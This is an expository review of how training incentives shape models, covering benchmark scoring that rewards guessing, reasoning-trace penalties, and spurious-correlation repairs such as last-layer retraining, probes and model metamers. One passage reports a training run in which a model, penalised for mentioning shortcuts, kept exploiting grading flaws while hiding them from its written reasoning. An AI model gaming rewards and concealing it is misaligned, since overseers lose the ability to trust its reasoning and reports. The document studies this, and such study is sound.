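Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, so that the same model can adjust and do well under both heavy and light penalties. If the threshold is not stated, a model that often abstains does well under a heavy penalty and one that readily guesses does well under a light penalty, but neither is best in general. They also want established benchmarks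 to adopt the rule, because a separate test for hallucinations has little effect if all the others still reward guessing.

Partial credit for abstaining also discourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" earns t, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in training by adding a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is better evidence than the scoring argument alone because it shows that changing the reward changes how often a model answers wrongly.

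Hallucinations can arise before a model is graded. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model fitted closely to error-free text will still produce some falsehoods. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share of false answers should be at least about the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, a model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Grading then affects whether later training corrects this tendency or reinforces it. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded when the search fails.

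These results all concern a model's answers, but a model that guesses may still represent its uncertainty internally. Kalai and colleagues cite work that predicted from a model's internal activity whether its answers were accurate. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines the internals of ten open models to find the mechanism that makes them answer instead of abstaining. If models already represent their uncertainty, a different scoring rule only needs to get them to use it when answering, which is easier than getting them to develop it.

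### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

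The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't measure how much the model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers on the same test than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, and its rate of 59% doesn't mean that most of its answers were wrong. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 59% is wrong on 23.6% of all questions. One that answers 40% correctly and has a rate of 4% is wrong on 2.4%. The first model leads by 60 to 40 on accuracy, but with a penalty of one point for each mistake, the two are nearly level, at about 36 and 38.

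The wide range of rates also qualifies the argument of Kalai and colleagues. All these developers compete on benchmarks that mostly reward guessing, yet one of the models hardly guesses, so a developer can evidently train against the incentive the benchmarks create.

Some rankings have begun to change the incentive to guess. The Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing. Suppose the second part is 1 minus the guessing rate, and a model has answered half of the N questions, all correctly, and abstained on the rest. Answering one more adds 10/N points if it is right and subtracts 5/(0.5N) = 10/N points if it is wrong, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% confident. These two parts make up just 15% of the index. The index also bases 60% of its weight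 on private questions or answers, which makes memorising them harder but does not change the value of a guess.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check how the model reached its result. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. A shortcut here means a way to earn the reward without doing the task, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

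If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), yet a designer who measured only the wording would have concluded that the penalty worked. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very probably caused the decline in mentions. The experiment was small and was not used for any model that Google released, so the size of the effect in a large model is uncertain.

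The reasoning is text that the model produces, so these figures, like the guessing rates, describe its behaviour. They don't show whether its internal layers still distinguished a shortcut from a proper solution.

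## Whether an ignored distinction is missing or only unused

Wrong answers leave a similar question open. When a network calls a wolf on a lawn a Samoyed, its last hidden layer may contain no trace of the muzzle, a faint trace, or a clear one that the lawn outweighs. Suppose that a positive score means "wolf" and that background and muzzle each add something to it:

| State of the muzzle in the last hidden layer | Background adds | Muzzle adds | Score |
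|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, but with too little weight | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Faint | −3 | +0.03 | −2.97 |
| Missing | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The network's answer is "Samoyed" in every row, but the repair differs between rows. Removing competing cues such as the lawn from the input shows whether the muzzle can then determine the answer. A probe shows whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations can detect the muzzle, whether or not the network uses it. Retraining only the last layer shows whether reweighting the existing features would correct the answer.

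### Birds without their backgrounds

The Waterbirds test consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. A network has to tell land birds from water birds. The standard training set has 4,795 images, of which only 240 show a land bird on water or a water bird on land.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of this set that differed in how often the background matched the label. They tested each network on all four combinations of bird and background, then on the same birds against plain grey:

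| Background matched the label in training | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Trained on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training data for the network in the third row contained no water birds on land or land birds on water. The network did worse than chance on one of these combinations, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. Its representation evidently contained information about the bird, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

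The network in the last row was trained on grey images, so it could not have learned that water goes with water birds, but backgrounds still lowered its accuracy to 75.2%. Unfamiliar backgrounds can lower accuracy even when a network has learned no shortcut, so a low score on unusual backgrounds doesn't prove that the network learned one from its training labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the two parts of the picture contributed almost independently:

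score for the whole image ≈ score for the bird alone + score for the background alone

This is the same arithmetic as in the first row of the table of wolves. The result also held when the researchers swapped the roles, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. The two always matched in training, and worst-group accuracy was 36.1% with the birds in place and 92.7% without them. The networks came to rely on birds when birds predicted the label, so the effect is not specific to backgrounds.

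### Retraining the last layer

If the features are already there, only their weights need to change. Kirichenko and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Train the network on all the data as usual, shortcut included.
2. Take a small set of examples with known groups, keep all those in the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
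3. Run these examples through the frozen network and record the activity in its last hidden layer.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a logistic regression from the recorded activity to the label, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat the draw and the regression ten times, average the weights and use them as the new last layer.

The regression is a linear probe for the intended label whose predictions replace the network's own. On the standard Waterbirds set, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some fall is expected, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, in which the background predicts the label well. Worst-group accuracy in predicting blond hair from photographs of faces rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. On MultiNLI, where words such as "no" are the shortcut, it rose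 less, from 65.9% to 74.7%.

A small balanced set is enough to reweight features a network already has, but not to learn those features. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to find out what more elaborate training methods change. The best known, group DRO, uses group labels throughout training to lower the loss on whichever group is doing worst. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for standard training. After the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, group DRO reached 90.0% and standard training 91.1%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat standard training by more than one or two points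 once both had a new last layer. Group DRO's advantage came mostly from better last-layer weights for features that standard training also learns.

### Where the bird features came from

The bird features that networks have after training on Waterbirds, despite its shortcut, may come from pretraining rather than from the Waterbirds labels. The networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose thousand classes include many kinds of bird. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds images and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to only 92.9%. For a larger network pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, accuracy was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. They conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as their main measure of how well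 a method learns features.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%, close to guessing. Training on fewer than 5,000 images was apparently not enough to learn what distinguishes the birds. On the much larger collection of faces, a new last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of a randomly initialized network from 39.8% to 85.0%, nearly as high as with pretraining. So standard training can learn a core feature in the presence of a shortcut, but the well-known Waterbirds results mostly reflect features already learned from the labels used in pretraining.

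### Digits above clothes and vehicles

Kirichenko and colleagues trained their networks on paired images starting from random weights, so pretraining cannot explain those results. The pairs follow the design of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the vehicle below a digit. The upper half always showed a 0 or a 1. The lower half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

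When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. A probe fitted to the last convolutional layer, using balanced images, could accurately identify what the lower half showed when it was digits or clothes, but not vehicles. When the upper digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, the probe succeeded with vehicles too, because the exceptions left some error that only the vehicles could reduce.

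A probe can succeed even if the network learned nothing from the kind of image being probed. In a control experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digits alone and then fitted the same kind of probe to the lower half of full pairs. It reached 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. The result for clothes was about the same as for the network trained on perfectly matched pairs, so that network's successful probe does not show that it had learned anything from clothes. Features that tell a 0 from a 1 evidently also help to tell a coat from a dress. For the digits, the network trained on pairs reached 99%, clearly above the control, so it had learned something about the lower half.

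A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline from a network that had no training incentive to learn the feature. The baseline can be an untrained network or the pretrained network from which training started.

The improvement from reweighting existing features is also limited. In a test with coloured digits, a small network trained on data where colour always matched the label scored 0% on its worst group. A new last layer raised the score to 77.3%, but the same network reached 94.5% when trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to the label. Closing that 17-point gap required better features. Similarly, in a test of shape against texture, fitting a new last layer on repainted ImageNet photographs raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues had reached by training all the layers on them.

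### When the core feature is the noisier one

In Waterbirds the bird always gives the right label and the background gives it 95% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, examine what happens when the core feature is the less reliable of the two. In their model, the label y is the core feature c plus some noise, and the shortcut s is the label plus some other noise:

y = c + noise with variance C
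s = y + noise with variance S

The best prediction in training mixes the two features:

αc + (1 − α)s, where α = S / (C + S)

With C = 0.1 and S = 0.4, the core feature gets a weight of 0.8. With the variances swapped, it gets 0.2.

If a network's only hidden unit computes this mixture, a new last layer can only multiply that unit by a constant. When the shortcut loses its link with the label after deployment and becomes noise, the new layer therefore scales the core feature and the noise equally. If the core feature c has a variance of 1, it contributes 0.8² × 1 to the unit's variance in the first case and the noise contributes 0.2² × 0.4, or about 2% of the total. In the second case, noise makes up 62%. Larger networks can keep features more separate, but Ye and colleagues prove a comparable limit for two-layer linear networks with fewer hidden units than inputs.

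They then tested the idea on Waterbirds by flipping some of the bird labels while the background stayed 95% reliable. Starting with networks pretrained on ImageNet, they fitted a new last layer before and after training on Waterbirds and compared the worst-group accuracies. With correct labels, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. With 10% of the labels flipped, the bird disagreed with the label twice as often as the background did, and training lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, so the network had represented birds better before training on the noisy labels. On paired images of digits and objects, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which half was noisier.

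Ye and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps training on the labels from changing some of the features. They summarise the pretrained network's activity by its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and freeze them. A second copy of the network then trains on the labels alongside these frozen features. On Waterbirds, with 10% of the labels wrong, this raised worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 92.4%. Frozen features alone did slightly better, at 93.1%, so the method works there mainly by preserving what the network had learned from ImageNet.

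### Patches beside skin lesions

Medical images are a harder test, because ImageNet's classes do not include diseases. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used the photographs of skin lesions in which almost half of the benign cases have a coloured patch beside the lesion. No malignant case has one, so the researchers pasted patches into some malignant images to obtain the missing group. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on a balanced selection from 240 images:

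| Group | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The network now detects many more of the malignant lesions, but it also mislabels 22% of the benign lesions without a patch as malignant, up from 6%. Part of this change may come from the class balance rather than the patches. Benign cases made up 88% of the original training images but only half of the retraining images, which by itself makes a classifier more likely to label a lesion malignant. The 98.6% is also hard to interpret, since the new last layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches.

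Le and colleagues checked individual hidden units for any remaining influence of the patches. The new last layer gave 96% of the units a weight of zero, including units that responded mainly to patches. Some of the units it kept responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when one was present. A last layer cannot keep such a unit's response to the lesion and drop its response to the patch unless another unit happens to cancel the patch response. This evidence comes from maps of the image regions that activate each unit, and Le and colleagues warn that these maps may be inaccurate.

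A new last layer may also change little. Izmailov and colleagues tried one on the chest X-rays in which most collapsed lungs have a drain, and often found no improvement. They infer that these networks already weighted their features well. If so, the lower accuracy on patients without a drain comes from the features themselves, and no choice of weights in the last layer will fix it.

### Features that take up little of a representation

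A feature can also be easy to overlook because it accounts for little of the activity in a layer, even when the network depends on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on two tasks using lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy task was to detect whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard task was to detect whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. Each task had its own output, so the two features were not alternative ways to predict the same label, and the networks performed both tasks perfectly on new lists.

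To compare the two features inside the network, Lampinen and colleagues calculated how much of the activity each one accounts for:

share = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h|²)

Here h is the last hidden layer's activity minus its average, and ĥ is the best linear prediction of h from the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a review of these experiments for neuroscientists, reports a share of over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

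The order of learning explains part of the gap, which narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first. The rest arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can detect that exactly one of two entries is 1 by checking for "either but not both" or by checking for each of the two possible cases. Its activity then reflects these intermediate steps more than the final result. When the researchers counted all patterns of the four entries as part of the hard feature, and the networks had learned that feature first, the gap disappeared. Frequency also matters, since a feature present in 10% of the examples had a smaller share than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

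The bias can favour features that are harder to learn. ResNets trained to name an object's colour, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, although they learned it most slowly. Convolutional networks without skip connections favoured colour. A feature's large share of the representation therefore isn't a reliable sign that the feature was simple or that the network needs it more.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the small share mattered by shifting the activity along the direction of the hard feature. This reversed the network's answers to the hard question but not to the easy one, and the shift required was smaller than the one needed to reverse the easy answers. Methods that extract the largest patterns can miss such a feature. When they kept only the two strongest principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance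 on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. Lampinen and colleagues expect a similar bias in sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in language models, because these are trained to reproduce as much of the activity as possible.

Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Some networks that computed the same kind of hard feature looked more similar to networks that computed only easy features than to each other. So researchers who compare a network with brain recordings might find a close match that is due only to the easy features.

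The bias also affects classifiers trained on a finished network's representation. When both features predicted a new label well, these classifiers relied more on the easy one. Last-layer retraining therefore needs balanced examples, because without them the new last layer would tend to rely on the prominent shortcut again.

Probes avoid part of this problem because they can amplify a faint feature, but they can also detect features the network never learned. A probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

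### Blocking what a network has already learned

Last-layer retraining needs examples that break the shortcut. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tries to avoid the shortcut without such examples, training only on the pairs of digits and vehicles in which both halves always match the label. He trains a small network and finds the three input directions that matter most in each of its weight matrices. He then trains again from new random weights, removing those directions from every update so that the new network has to solve the task in some other way. Each further round blocks three more directions.

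In the first rounds, swapping the digits made almost every answer wrong and swapping the vehicles changed nothing. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles made well over half of the answers wrong. Validation error also rose, because vehicles are harder to recognise than digits. Probes on the middle layers identified the vehicles with 65.1% accuracy in early networks and 69.3% in late ones. This gain is small compared with the change in the answers, so the early networks may already have held much of the vehicle information that such a small network can extract. Training with Muon, the optimiser that strengthens weaker directions in the gradient, did not make the network use the vehicles.

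The method did not work on larger networks. Yunis trained several ResNet-18s on small ImageNet photographs, combined their features and fitted a probe for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Ordinary networks with different random starts reached 29.8% accuracy and networks with blocked directions reached 30.4%, a difference within the margin of error. He suspects that the blocked networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. A related method, which penalises each new network for representing images the same way as earlier ones, reached 35.7%. But in language modelling, none of his methods clearly beat a set of ordinary networks. The similarity penalty made the language models' representations less alike, but their predictions stayed much the same.

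### Images that a network cannot tell apart

A failed probe can't prove that information is missing, as the Othello network showed. Stronger evidence would be two inputs that differ in some respect but produce the same activity. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, construct such inputs, which they call model metamers. They start from random noise x′ and change its pixels step by step until its activity at a chosen layer matches that of a natural photograph x:

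x′ ← x′ − η · ∂/∂x′ ( |h(x′) − h(x)| / |h(x)| )

The same kind of step that updates the weights in training can instead change the image while the weights stay fixed. If each layer takes only the previous layer's output as input, two images that match exactly at one layer also match at every later layer. No probe of those layers and no new last layer could then tell the images apart.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People could often recognise metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance, about 6%, for those made from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as they did the original photographs. This held for all ten image classifiers tested, some trained on much larger datasets than ImageNet. Networks that recognise spoken words showed the same pattern. The networks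 had become invariant to differences that people see or hear immediately.

This excessive invariance also appeared in networks trained without labels, so labels alone do not explain it. When people failed to recognise one network's metamers, other networks tended to fail too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network and not required by the task. Several changes in training made the metamers easier to recognise. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the most effective was adversarial training, which adds small changes to the images to cause errors, but none of the training changes closed the gap with people.

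Metamers are good evidence that a network has lost a distinction, with two reservations. First, their activity matches very closely but not exactly, and experiments by Lampinen and colleagues show that a small part of the activity can carry a feature the network needs. Second, metamers are artificial. A network that responds to patterned noise as it does to a dog may still separate every real dog from every real wolf. To show that it can't, researchers would need to find a natural-looking Samoyed and wolf that produce the same activity.

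### Choosing a repair

The tests point to different repairs, and it makes sense to begin with the cheapest:

| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A new last layer, fitted on balanced examples, corrects the errors | The feature is present but has too little weight | Keep the new last layer |
| A new last layer fails, but a probe reads the feature from an earlier layer | Later layers have weakened the feature or mixed it with the shortcut | Retrain the later layers on balanced examples |
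| No probe beats its baseline, but a network trained to predict the feature can do so from the same inputs | The original labels gave training too little reason to learn it | Finer or more accurate labels, more examples without the shortcut, or different pretraining |
| Even a network trained to predict the feature fails | The inputs may not contain it | Higher resolution, a wider crop or another measurement |

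Reweighting takes only minutes on a single graphics processor, but someone must know the shortcut well enough to assemble balanced examples. It also can't correct a bad label, such as medical bills or the radiologists' grade for knees. Designers have to replace these labels, because a new last layer trained on them would learn the same gaps.

New labels do not help if the difference has already disappeared from the input, as can happen when designers shrink an X-ray. They also do not help if augmentation removes a colour difference from every training image, but in that case the designers only need to change the augmentation.

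The last row of the table is the hardest to establish, because training can fail on a feature that the inputs do contain. Networks learned Paren's parity features, for example, only after longer training. A useful check is to ask an expert to make the distinction from exactly the pixels that the network receives. If the expert succeeds, the information is there, but failure doesn't prove that it is missing, since networks have recognised recorded race in X-rays when experts could not.
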